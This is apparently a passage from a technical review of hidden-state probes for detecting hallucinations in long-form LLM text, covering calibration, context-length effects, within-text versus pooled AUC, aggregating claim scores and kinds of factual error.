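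A thousand labels cost less than $10 from a search-based checker, or $100 to $150 at the rate that Min, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers. Human labels are probably worth the extra money here, because a scale fitted to an automated checker's labels will reproduce its tendency to mark obscure facts as wrong. Labeling ten claims from each of 100 biographies would also be better than labeling every claim in seventeen, because claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together.

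Even a well-fitted correction gives every claim with the same score the same probability, which is a problem when some kinds of claims are false more often than others. Suppose 100 claims in a set of biographies score 0.5. Sixty are dates, of which 12 are false, and 40 are citations, of which 32 are false. Overall, 44% are false, so a single correction for all claims changes 0.5 to 0.44. That is right on average, but much too high for the dates (20%) and much too low for the citations (80%). The developer would have to fit a separate correction for each group, which multiplies the number of labels needed. If 1,000 labels are spread evenly over ten groups, a 20% error rate in any one group has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

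Calibration does differ between groups in practice. The forecasting probe's calibration error was more than twice as large on questions from one outside news source as on those from the other. Xi and colleagues found that a correction to a model's stated confidence, fitted on one dataset, transfers poorly to others. A correction fitted to biographies may similarly fail on medical answers.

A low overall error can also hide large errors within a group. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which tested a confidence probe on step-by-step reasoning, points out that a probe can be well calibrated overall yet err differently on each type of failure, because incorrect answers are a minority of the data. On a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues' probe had an overall calibration error of only 0.030. But on questions where the model chose the same wrong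 answer however they ordered the options, the probe gave that answer an average probability of 0.67 of being correct.

In the second example, Xi and colleagues picked the questions because the answers were wrong, and any imperfect probe will look overconfident on a group chosen that way. A user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which questions belong to that group, so the scores can't be corrected separately for it. Users can see whether a claim is a date or a citation, so more labels would solve the problem for those groups.

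### Whose confidence a score expresses

The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text written by models other than the one whose hidden states they read. A probe's score therefore need not reflect the confidence of the model that wrote the text.

The loss was larger when Han and colleagues tested their probes on biographies by GPT-4o-mini, at 0.10 with the 3B Llama as the reader and 0.05 with the 405B. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes on larger models did better on every model's text, though they note that larger models get more added weights, which may explain part of the advantage. Both results fit the view that the score reflects the facts the reading model has learned, since a larger model has learned more of them and can recognise more errors.

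A score is therefore best understood as the probability that a claim is false, given what a particular reader can tell about it. Two calibrated readers can give the same claim different scores. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false. A reader who knows nothing about the subject gives every claim 0.20 and is calibrated. A second reader gives 0.05 to 60 claims, of which 3 are false, and 0.425 to the other 40, of which 17 are false, and is also calibrated. The two readers score each of those 60 claims differently, but both scores are correct given what each reader can tell.

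Even when a probe scores its own model's answers, the score seems to depend more on how reliable the model is on the subject than on whether a particular answer is right. Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer each question ten times. The probe's AUC across all TriviaQA answers was 0.948, but it fell to 0.743 when they compared only correct and incorrect answers to the same question. On NQ-open, it fell from 0.826 to 0.587. A probe might therefore give a high score to both the right and the wrong birth year of an obscure person. Those scores could be calibrated on average and still be little help in choosing between the two years.

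This affects calibration when the reader and the writer differ in ability. Suppose a developer calibrates a probe for Llama-3.1 8B on that model's own biographies, where 45.9% of the claims are false, and then uses it to check biographies by the 70B model, where 28.6% are false. The base-rate correction would turn a score of 0.60 into 0.41. But the correction assumes that true claims have the same distribution of hidden states in both sets of biographies, and they don't, because some of the 70B model's true statements are about things the 8B model never learned. The scores for obscure but true claims would probably still be too high after the correction. Neither Han and colleagues nor Obeso and colleagues report calibration error for text by another model. A developer who wants to monitor GPT-4o-mini with a Llama probe would need labelled GPT-4o-mini text to set the scale, and would have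 to recheck it whenever either model changed.

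## How does the length of the text before a claim change the score?

Even if a probe has been calibrated on the right kind of text, the same score may mean something different at the end of a response than at the start. The hidden state at each later claim depends on more earlier text, and the model may also make more mistakes late in a response. Researchers have measured how the model's accuracy changes much more often than how the probe's scores change.

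### What earlier text adds to a hidden state

As a simplification, suppose the hidden state at a claim is the sum of a part *f* that depends on the current fact and a part *c* that depends on everything before it. The linear probe's total, before σ turns it into a score, is then

w · h + b = w · f + w · c + b.

In short-form training, w · c hardly varies, because every example is a question followed by a brief answer. The constant *b* can offset it, so training does little to make the score independent of *c*. In a long text, w · c can take other values.

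The effect of earlier text on the AUC depends on whether it changes w · f + b by the same amount for every claim. Suppose w · f + b is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 for false claims and −1 for true ones. The AUC is then 0.92. If the earlier text adds 1 for every claim, the AUC stays at 0.92, but a typical true claim scores 0.50 instead of 0.27. If it instead adds a random amount to each claim, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the AUC falls to 0.84. Neighbouring claims share almost all of their earlier text, so they probably get similar additions. A probe may therefore rank claims within one biography better than claims pooled from many.

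*c* can include the length of the response. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used linear probes on a small Qwen model to estimate how many tokens the model still had to write. The probes' error decreased mostly across the middle third of the layers and then levelled off, so this information is present in the layers that hallucination probes usually use.

A probe trained on short answers could learn to use the remaining length of the response, because wrong answers tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that response length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), a confidence score computed from the first token of a short answer was lower for longer answers. On one quiz set, this relation almost vanished after controlling for whether the answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a weak correlation remained for two of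 the three models (−0.17 and −0.18). In a biography, the remaining length depends mostly on the prompt and on how much the model has already written, so a probe that had learned to treat length as a warning sign would raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the claim.

Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long texts transferred well to short answers, but probes trained on short answers lost accuracy on long texts. This fits the account above, because long texts contain claims at many positions, so training on them penalises weights that respond to whatever came earlier. The evidence is weak, though, because the short-answer test used filtered quiz questions, which are also easier.

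### Length or content

No published study appears to report how the accuracy of a hallucination probe changes with the number of tokens before a claim. *Grounding Probes* tests inputs of up to about 2,700 tokens and describes longer contexts as untested.

The closest experiment holds the claim fixed and changes the text before it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe reads the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" and estimates whether that answer is factual. The team then placed conversations before the questions and scored both answers to each one. They summarised the results with a margin:

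margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)],

where φ is the probe's total before σ and the sum runs over the questions q. A positive margin means that the probe ranks the true answers higher.

For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly constant over the conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. In one conversation, for example, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Afterwards, the probe ranked false answers to questions about chakras above true ones. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

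This effect seems to depend on whether the earlier text commits the model to a position. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's classification flipped each time the speaker changed. Long text alone did not produce it, since the margin barely changed when the earlier text was a science fiction story written in response to a request for ten pages. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4B version, so it may be small in the 8B models on which most hallucination probes have been tested.

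The margin can't show whether the scores stayed calibrated, because it uses only the difference between the two answers' totals. If a conversation raised both totals by 2, the margin would be unchanged, but a probe with a fixed threshold would behave very differently.

These conversations were chosen to be extreme, but something similar could happen in an ordinary biography. Suppose one gives Ada Lovelace's birth year as 1816 and later says that she died in 1852 aged 35. She was 36, but 35 is consistent with the wrong birth year. A probe applied to "35" within the full text might give it a low score because it agrees with the earlier text, or a high score because the hidden state still contains traces of the earlier mistake. The experiments with Gemma suggest that the low score is somewhat more likely, but they didn't test biographies or errors this small.

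### How far the probe reads from the claim

A related problem arises when other text comes between the claim and the token the probe reads. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, built conversations from 5,202 true and false statements and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token. Probes trained on statements alone transferred well to short conversations that ended with the statement, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. Training on a short conversation instead did not help.

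Transfer to longer conversations improved greatly when a fixed closing phrase asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. A control phrase asking it to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit comes from always reading the hidden state after the same words. Han and colleagues' probe has a similar advantage because it nearly always reads the hidden state at the full stop of a short sentence.

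Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average hidden state of each format and topic before fitting or testing a probe. This removes any constant shift between formats, so even their good results don't show that a threshold fitted to bare statements would work in a conversation. A developer scoring a single new text would not know which average to subtract.

Other kinds of information can become harder or easier to detect as the text gets longer. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.4% accuracy at the prompt but only 75.4% at the twentieth generated token. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports the opposite for classifiers that identify which steering vector (a fixed set of numbers added to the hidden states) was active while a model wrote. Their accuracy was close to chance at the earliest tokens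 and much higher later. The review gets further away with each new token, whereas the steering vector affects every token. A false date, like the review, appears in one place, so a probe should read it at its own tokens. Entity probes already do this, which avoids the influence of later text but not of earlier text.

### The same fact, asked alone and in a list of five

The model's own accuracy also changes with position. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) introduced a benchmark called SLAQ to measure this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. It covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, a model answers five factual questions separately, and also answers one longer query that asks for all five facts. The team tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion weights and used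 a language model to judge their answers against the known ones. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

For nearly every model, the two versions of a fact were both right or both wrong in 73% to 78% of cases. For every model, more of these matches were wrong in both versions than right in both. For example, a model with 75% matches and a gap of 25 percentage points would get 50% of facts wrong both times, 25% right both times and 25% right only once. Most of the mismatches were facts that the model got right when asked about them alone but wrong in the long answer.

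Accuracy in the long answers fell by about 5 points per position, from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) also found more errors later in the responses of vision-language models, which describe images, but proposes that the cause is the context and not the length. In SLAQ, the later questions may also be harder, because a language model wrote the five questions from each article and may have started with the most prominent facts. The short answers could test this, because their accuracy should show the same decline if the later questions are harder.

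SLAQ also found that right and wrong answers come in runs. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which a right or wrong answer makes the next one more likely to be of the same kind. But models know some topics better than others, and that alone would produce runs. For example, a model that gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half would produce runs even if no answer influenced the next.

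| Answers just before the current one | Accuracy in SLAQ | Accuracy in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| No right answer | 30% | 33% |
| Four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| No wrong answer | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong answers | 24% | 26% |

The invented model reproduces the pattern closely, so the runs are weak evidence that one error causes another. But whatever the cause, a wrong answer early in a text is a good reason to doubt the next claim, and a probe that reads claims in place could learn to use it.

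SLAQ did not test a hallucination probe, but its error rates can illustrate how far a probe's scores might be off. Suppose a probe is calibrated on facts in the first position, where 48.7% of answers are false, and its average score stays at 0.487 throughout the response. In the fifth position, 69.9% of answers are false, so the scores would understate the error rate by about 21 percentage points. If the hidden states reflect lower confidence in the later facts, the scores will rise and close part of the gap. Scores from the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA rose in this way on harder questions.

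The team also examined whether a model computes a fact in the same way in both settings. They switched off each attention head and MLP layer in turn and recorded how much this lowered the model's preference for the answer token. They then added components to a set, most important first, until the set alone recovered at least 90% of the original preference. On average, the sets for the two settings shared 31.6% of their combined members when the model answered correctly in both, and 27.2% when it answered correctly in only one. A classifier using six such similarity measures predicted which group a fact belonged to with 76% accuracy (78% according to the paper's abstract), compared with 50% for guessing.

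This classifier can't serve as a hallucination detector, because it needs both answers and knowledge of the correct one. The low overlap is more relevant to probes, because it means that a model relies on substantially different components in the two settings even when it gives the right answer in both. A short-form probe's weights fit the hidden states that one set of components produces, and the other set may not represent the same fact in the same directions. However, the experiment covered only 240 facts and four Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters.

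### Asking for a longer answer

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, varied the length of whole responses. They had three models answer LongFact prompts with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens, and trained separate detectors for each limit. For each type of detector, they chose a layer using the shorter responses and used the same layer for the longer ones. One type was a probe on the last token. Another, the max-pooling detector, passes every token's hidden state through a small network that computes 256 features, keeps the highest value of each feature in the response, and combines these into one score.

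| Model | Token limit | Average length | Test responses labelled false | AUC, last-token probe | AUC, max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 256 | 188 | 83% | 0.648 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1,024 | 391 | 89% | 0.748 | 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 256 | 237 | 20% | 0.619 | 0.750 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,024 | 922 | 10% | 0.669 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 256 | 241 | 13% | 0.655 | 0.781 |
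| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,024 | 983 | 5% | 0.720 | 0.788 |

Most AUCs are higher for the longer responses, but this doesn't show that errors are easier to detect in long text. As Fujikawa and Sato point out, the prompts and the share of false responses also changed. At the higher limit, the training data for Llama-3.3-70B included only 35 false responses and the test data 75. With so few, the AUC of 0.788 has a margin of error of at least 0.06. Each detector also gives one score to a whole response, so the AUCs don't measure how well it would score a claim at a given position.

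The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the token limit. Raising the limit alone did not make the answers longer, so the team added an instruction to write about 180 words on three numbered aspects of the topic for the 256-token limit, or about 750 words on ten aspects for the 1,024-token limit. With the original prompts, 83.6% of Mistral-Nemo's responses and 72.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's counted as hallucinated. With the 256-token instruction, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. The rate for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not trained to follow instructions, barely changed (92.9% to 90.4%).

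For Mistral-Nemo, the odds of a false response fell by a factor of about 36, so a scale fitted under one prompt would be badly wrong under the other unless the scores changed too. Perhaps the instruction led the models to write general explanations instead of specific details they could get wrong.

Some of the fall may instead come from the labels. A longer response contains more claims, so it is more likely to contain an error. If 20% of Mistral-Nemo's 237-token responses contain an error, and errors are equally likely throughout the text, about 58% of its 922-token responses should contain one. The judge, GPT-5 mini, marked only 10% as containing an error. It had no search engine and may overlook single errors in a long and mostly sound answer. Its labels matched human ones for 95.3% of answers on another dataset, TruthfulQA, but Fujikawa and Sato say that this does not establish their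 accuracy on LongFact.

The max-pooling detector beat the last-token probe for every model and limit. Information about an error may fade after the model has written it, but if that were the main reason for the advantage, the advantage should grow with length. It grew for Mistral-Nemo, from 0.13 to 0.18, but shrank for the other two models.

### Reading each claim alone or in place

Han and colleagues' reader model processes each extracted claim by itself, so the hidden state is the same whether the claim came from the first sentence of a biography or the last. The length of the text before it therefore cannot change the score. In the simplified formula, *c* is nearly constant, as it was in short-form training.

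Scoring each claim in isolation therefore also ignores any real decline in accuracy. If later claims are false more often, as in SLAQ, an early claim and a late one that look equally plausible will still get the same score. A developer could correct for this by including the claim's position when fitting the scale, which requires labelled claims from different parts of the text.

Reading a claim in isolation may work better for facts that the model gets right when asked alone but wrong in a long answer. For the model that gets 50% of facts wrong both times and 25% right only once, suppose that 18 of those 25 points are facts it gets right only when asked alone. Its long answers are then wrong 68% of the time, and about a quarter of these errors concern facts it can state correctly when asked alone. A probe that reads the false claim in isolation could detect such an error, while a probe that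 reads it in place has to rely on a hidden state computed from the same context in which the model made the mistake.

Short-form training prepares a probe badly for catching slips about facts the model knows. Obeso and colleagues filtered TriviaQA for consistent answers, so their short-form training set contains few such slips. A probe trained this way may learn mainly to detect unfamiliar subjects. It would then give a low score to a wrong date in the life of a famous person, whether the date appeared alone or within a long text.

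The auxiliary model's wording of an extracted claim can also affect its score. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a model's confidence in a claim changed when the claim was reworded. In its tests on LongFact, the model's internal signals predicted the correctness of extracted claims no better than guessing, possibly because most tokens in a claim are unimportant words. Han and colleagues avoided these words by training a probe on the last token alone, and reached AUCs of about 0.75. Rewording could still change their scores. Averaging over several wordings would reduce this effect but require more computation.

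## What changes when one text holds dozens of claims?

A probe becomes harder to use as the number of claims in a text grows, even if it is equally accurate on every claim. A reader sees all the flags in a text together, so it matters how many are right and how often a text with no errors gets a flag.

### Forty entities and one threshold

On LongFact, the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues achieved about 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate. If a probe with those rates checks a text with 40 entities, 20% of which are false, it flags on average 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 of the 8 false entities and 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 of the 32 true ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of the entities are false, the same probe at the same threshold raises on average 1.4 correct flags and 3.8 wrong ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct.

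Low error rates are realistic for strong models. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. About 5.5% of the facts were false in 100-word biographies, and 9.5% in 500-word ones. With the same recall and false positive rate, a probe's precision would be 29% on the short biographies and 42% on the long ones. The error rates are rough, because the paper's checker disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 11% of facts.

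The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of true entities. At a 10% false positive rate, it is 10% for a single true answer and 97% (1 − 0.9³²) for 32 true entities with independent errors. Bringing it back to 10% for the whole text would require a false positive rate of about 0.33% per entity. If the scores of true and false entities are bell-shaped with equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.894 would then have a recall of only about 17%, so it would catch one or two of the false entities in the text that has 8. The same assumption gives a recall of 69% at a 10% false positive rate, close to the 68% that Obeso and colleagues measured for this probe.

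### Why the errors are not independent

The claims in a biography all concern one person, and the hidden states at neighbouring claims depend on nearly the same earlier text. If a probe's score rises when the subject is unfamiliar to the model, the probe will give high scores to many true claims about an obscure person and to few about a famous one.

If the false positive rate varies between texts but the overall rates stay the same, the probe still raises an average of 5.6 correct and 3.2 wrong flags per text, and its precision over many texts is still 64%. But the wrong flags are spread less evenly. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% in half of the texts and 18% in the other half, which averages 10%. With 32 true entities per text, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 48% in the first half and almost 100% in the second, or 74% overall. The first half averages 0.6 wrong flags per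 text and the second 5.8. In the extreme case, where the probe flags either every true entity in a text or none, the chance falls to 10%, but each affected text gets 32 wrong flags.

Earlier mistakes could also make errors cluster. Zhao and colleagues tested this by writing each biography as a series of 0s (supported facts) and 1s (unsupported facts) and computing the correlation between facts *k* places apart:

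r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)².

Here x_t is the value for fact *t* and x̄ is the biography's own error rate. The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent facts and close to 0 for facts further apart. Subtracting x̄ removes any difference in error rate between subjects, so a biography with 30% errors and one with 2% could both have correlations of 0. The result is therefore consistent with errors that are nearly independent within a text but occur at different rates in different texts.

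In a second test, the team changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as the birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. The share of correct facts in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%. In the second sentence it was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% without the change, and over all the later sentences it was 91.2%, compared with 90.8%. This suggests that the runs of right and wrong answers in SLAQ also come mostly from differences between topics, although SLAQ tested much smaller models and a wrong birth date affects few later facts.

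These tests concern the model's errors. A probe's scores could be more strongly correlated with one another than the errors are, because the scores may also reflect traces of earlier mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues found that a better explanation for the higher error rate of long biographies is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. GPT-4o was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics, such as early life and career, than when it wrote 400 words on one. Putting more text before a section of fixed length made almost no difference to accuracy. A claim's position may matter less than how much the model has already written about the same topic.

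### Telling subjects apart, or telling claims apart

Most studies report a pooled AUC, which compares every false claim in the test set with every true one, so differences between subjects also affect it. Within-text AUC compares only claims from the same text.

Suppose a test set has two biographies with ten claims each. The first is about a famous person and has 2 false claims, and the second is about an obscure person and has 8. A probe that detects only obscurity gives every claim in the first biography a score of 0.2 and every claim in the second 0.8. There are 100 ways to pair a false claim with a true one. In 64 pairs, the false claim is from the obscure person's biography and the true one is from the famous person's, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 32 pairs, both claims are from the same biography and tie, and the probe ranks the other 4 pairs wrongly. Counting each tie as half,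 the pooled AUC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, but the within-text AUC is 0.50. A reader could use the scores to see that the second biography is less reliable, but not to find its two true claims.

The pooled figure hardly reflects comparisons within a text when the test set is large. Obeso and colleagues tested on responses to 1,000 LongFact prompts. If those responses are similar in size and error rate, only about one in a thousand of the pairs compared comes from the same response.

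The nearest published measurements use short answers. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) had language models answer each question ten times, then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B with three detectors trained on labelled answers. HARP uses the last layer, ACT-ViT uses a grid of layers and tokens, and LOTUS, their own method, uses summaries of nine middle layers.

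| Detector | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, same question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| LOTUS | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |

On TruthfulQA, HARP loses almost 0.10 when it can no longer benefit from differences between questions. On TyDiQA-GP, the detectors lose almost nothing, probably because each question comes with a passage containing the answer, so it matters less whether the model knows the subject. Biographies written from memory are more like TruthfulQA in this respect. The probe of Xi and colleagues lost about twice as much as HARP in the same kind of comparison on TriviaQA.

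These figures may understate how well probes work on long texts. Ten answers to one question are equally difficult, but a biography mixes easy facts, such as a nationality, with hard ones, such as the year of a minor award. A probe can use that difference to rank claims within a text.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They trained a classifier on question embeddings from a small sentence-embedding model with no access to Llama-3-8B, which answered the questions. The classifier predicted Llama's errors with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on five short-form datasets and 0.69 on a long-form one called Explain. Since it gives one score per question, all claims in an answer would share that score, and its AUC for claims within one answer would be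 exactly 0.5.

Seo and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama's hidden states, read just as the answer begins. Its AUC on Explain was 0.85, but it fell to 0.69 when the test questions came from different domains than the training questions. The classifier that used only the questions scored 0.62 in that setting, so the hidden states added just 0.07. This probe reads no claims, so a probe that reads a date at its own tokens could do better. Still, a high AUC is weak evidence of claim-level detection unless a study compares it with a baseline like the question-only classifier. *PARALLAX* makes such a comparison and treats any AUC above 0.85 as suspect unless it is at least 0.05 higher than that of a classifier that reads only an embedding of the text.

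Short-form training does little to teach a probe to rank claims within a text. The trivia set of Obeso and colleagues has one answer per question, so no training example contains both a true and a false claim. Responses in the long-form training set mix true and false entities, so a probe that gave every entity in a response the same score would have a high loss. This difference could explain some of the 0.10 AUC gap between short-form and long-form training, but the pooled figures can't show how much.

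### From claim scores to a verdict on the text

A developer may also need one verdict per text, for example to decide which responses a person should check. The simplest rules use the maximum, mean, or sum of the claim scores. If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of false claims.

| Text | Highest score | Mean score | Expected number of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 claims, one scored 0.90 and the rest 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 2.9 |
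| B: 40 claims, all scored 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
| C: 10 claims, all scored 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Ranking texts by their highest claim score makes A the worst, which suits a lawyer who can't accept even one invented citation. If the texts have similar numbers of claims, the scores need no calibration, since only their order matters. But the highest score tends to rise with the number of claims, so a threshold chosen on short texts will flag too many long ones. The span-max rule is biased towards long spans in the same way.

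The mean of the claim scores doesn't rise with the length of the text, but one serious error among dozens of claims barely affects it. If the scores are right on average, the mean is a valid estimate of the share of false claims, even if individual scores are too high or too low.

The expected number of false claims is the most useful figure for planning how much checking a text needs. Adding up the probe's scores estimates it even if the claims aren't independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. However, the effect of any constant bias in the scores grows with the number of claims. Suppose a probe has learned its annotator's tendency to mark true entities as false, and its scores average 0.20 where only 5% of entities are false. In a text with 40 entities, the scores add up to 8, although only 2 entities are false.

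Another common question is whether a text contains any error. If the scores are calibrated and errors are independent, the probability is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the score of claim *i*. Forty claims scored 0.05 each give 87%. The result is sensitive to small mistakes in low scores. If the correct score for each claim were 0.02, the probability would be 55%. The subject's influence on the error rate distorts this estimate less if the scores already reflect it.

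Hallucinations are harder to detect when claims are grouped, even within a single sentence. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested methods that don't use probes, such as checking whether other sampled responses support a claim. The best method in each setting had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80 for single claims, but no method exceeded 0.716 for sentences. A sentence often mixes true and false claims, so a single false claim can determine its label.

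Another option is to skip the claim scores and train a detector on whole-text labels, which are cheaper. Fujikawa and Sato did this with max-pooling. Averaging over the tokens also beat reading a token at a fixed position in all of their LongFact tests, so most of the benefit seems to come from reading the whole response.

### Stopping at the first alarm

Obeso and colleagues used a program that checked each token's probe score as a model answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any score exceeded a threshold, the program stopped the model and answered "I don't know" or something similar. They used LoRA probes trained with the KL penalty. The first four columns show the published results at a threshold of 0.5, and the last two are calculated from them.

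| Model | Questions attempted, before | After | Accuracy on attempts, before | After | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% | 2.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% | 7.6% | 18.6% | 37.6% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 61% | 87% |
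| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 11.3% | 71% | 87% |

For every 100 questions, Llama-3.3-70B originally gave about 21 correct answers and 55 wrong ones. With the rule, it gave between 9 and 10 of each. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use. For Qwen, the rule avoided 87% of wrong answers, but wrong answers were so common that they still made up 89% of the answers it gave.

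Stopping 83% of wrong answers and 55% of correct ones corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72, if the scores for both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread. The LoRA probe for the same model reached 0.98 on the filtered TriviaQA questions, though with a weaker penalty. SimpleQA includes the uncertain cases that the filter removes. A correct answer there may be a lucky guess about an obscure subject, and a probe will tend to score such a guess like a wrong answer.

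The same rule would stop long texts far more often, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose the probe has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and its errors are independent. If a fifth of the entities are false, each entity has a 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% chance of triggering the rule, and the text would stop on average at the fourth or fifth entity. If 5% are false, the chance is 13%, and the text would stop at about the eighth. Even then, fewer than 1 in 200 texts would reach the end of their 40 entities. Tokens between entities could also trigger the rule.

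Most long texts contain an error, so a rule that stops the text at the first flagged claim would cut most of them short, even with a perfect probe. If 5% of entities are false and the errors are independent, 87% of texts with 40 entities contain at least one error. In a short answer, the rule withholds one claim that is probably wrong, but in a biography it also withholds every true claim that would have followed. A long text therefore needs a local response, such as removing or correcting the flagged entity, as in Goodfire's system.

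Clustering would let more texts finish, but mostly those on familiar subjects. A text with no false entities has a 45% chance of getting through all 40 entities if the false positive rate is 2%, but only about a 1 in 2,800 chance if the rate is 18%. A user who asked for biographies would often get a complete one of a famous person but almost never one of an obscure person, even if every claim would have been true.

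## Which kinds of error do probes catch, and which do they miss?

A probe with 70% recall might catch 70% of the errors of each kind, or nearly all errors of some kinds and few of others. The table lists seven kinds of error, mostly with examples about Ada Lovelace, who was born in December 1815 and died in November 1852, aged 36.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented name or citation | A biography cites an article in a journal that doesn't exist. |
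| Real entity in a false relation | "She was the daughter of Percy Shelley." |
| Slightly wrong number | "She was born in 1816." |
| Unverifiable detail | "She disliked the smell of lilies." |
| Consistent misconception | Whenever someone asks, the model answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | The document gives her birth year as 1815, and the model's summary gives 1816. |
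| Reasoning error | "She was born in 1815 and died in 1852, so she lived to 37." |

These kinds of error overlap, because some describe the false statement and others describe how the model came to write it. For example, "born in 1816" is a slightly wrong number whether the model guessed the year or would give the same year every time.

### Names, dates and numbers

Obeso and colleagues used spaCy to label names, dates and similar expressions in the texts that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for their LongFact++ prompts. They computed the probes' AUC for each category with at least 200 examples. Dates, people and organisations were the most common categories. The AUC was broadly similar across all the categories tested, for both the linear and the LoRA probe, and the team concludes that the probes' failures are spread fairly evenly over entity types.

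A probe's AUC for each category of entity doesn't show which kinds of error it catches. Wrong dates include guesses, misconceptions and dates that belong to another event, so a probe could miss most errors of one kind and still have the same AUC for dates as for people. spaCy also has no category for citations or false relations.

Invented identifiers seem easy to catch, although hidden states may add little. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave two models descriptions of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses and asked for their catalogue numbers. An answer counted as false if it included a number absent from the catalogue. Adding a hidden-state probe to a classifier that already used everything else available, including the text, the token probabilities and repeated answers, raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for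 Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen's answers, a classifier that read only the catalogue numbers already had an AUC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Some of the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, which helps such a classifier. A probe might contribute more for journal articles, which have no short list of valid numbers to learn.

Slightly wrong numbers are probably harder to catch. Obeso and colleagues told their annotator to look for things the model has plainly made up, not "errors due to small technicalities". Some near misses are therefore probably labeled true in the training data, which teaches the probe to give them low scores. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several statistics of a model's internal values on factual errors at three levels of severity, and every statistic detected the more severe errors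 better. These statistics are not trained probes, but they use the same kind of information.

For unverifiable details, the published scores can't separate success from failure, because the labels count such details as false even when they are true.

### Real entities in false relations

Obeso and colleagues describe false relations as the core limitation of their method. These errors are visible in long phrases such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", but only four of the 50 randomly sampled spans they publish contain a verb and read more like claims than entities. They don't report a separate AUC for claim-like spans.

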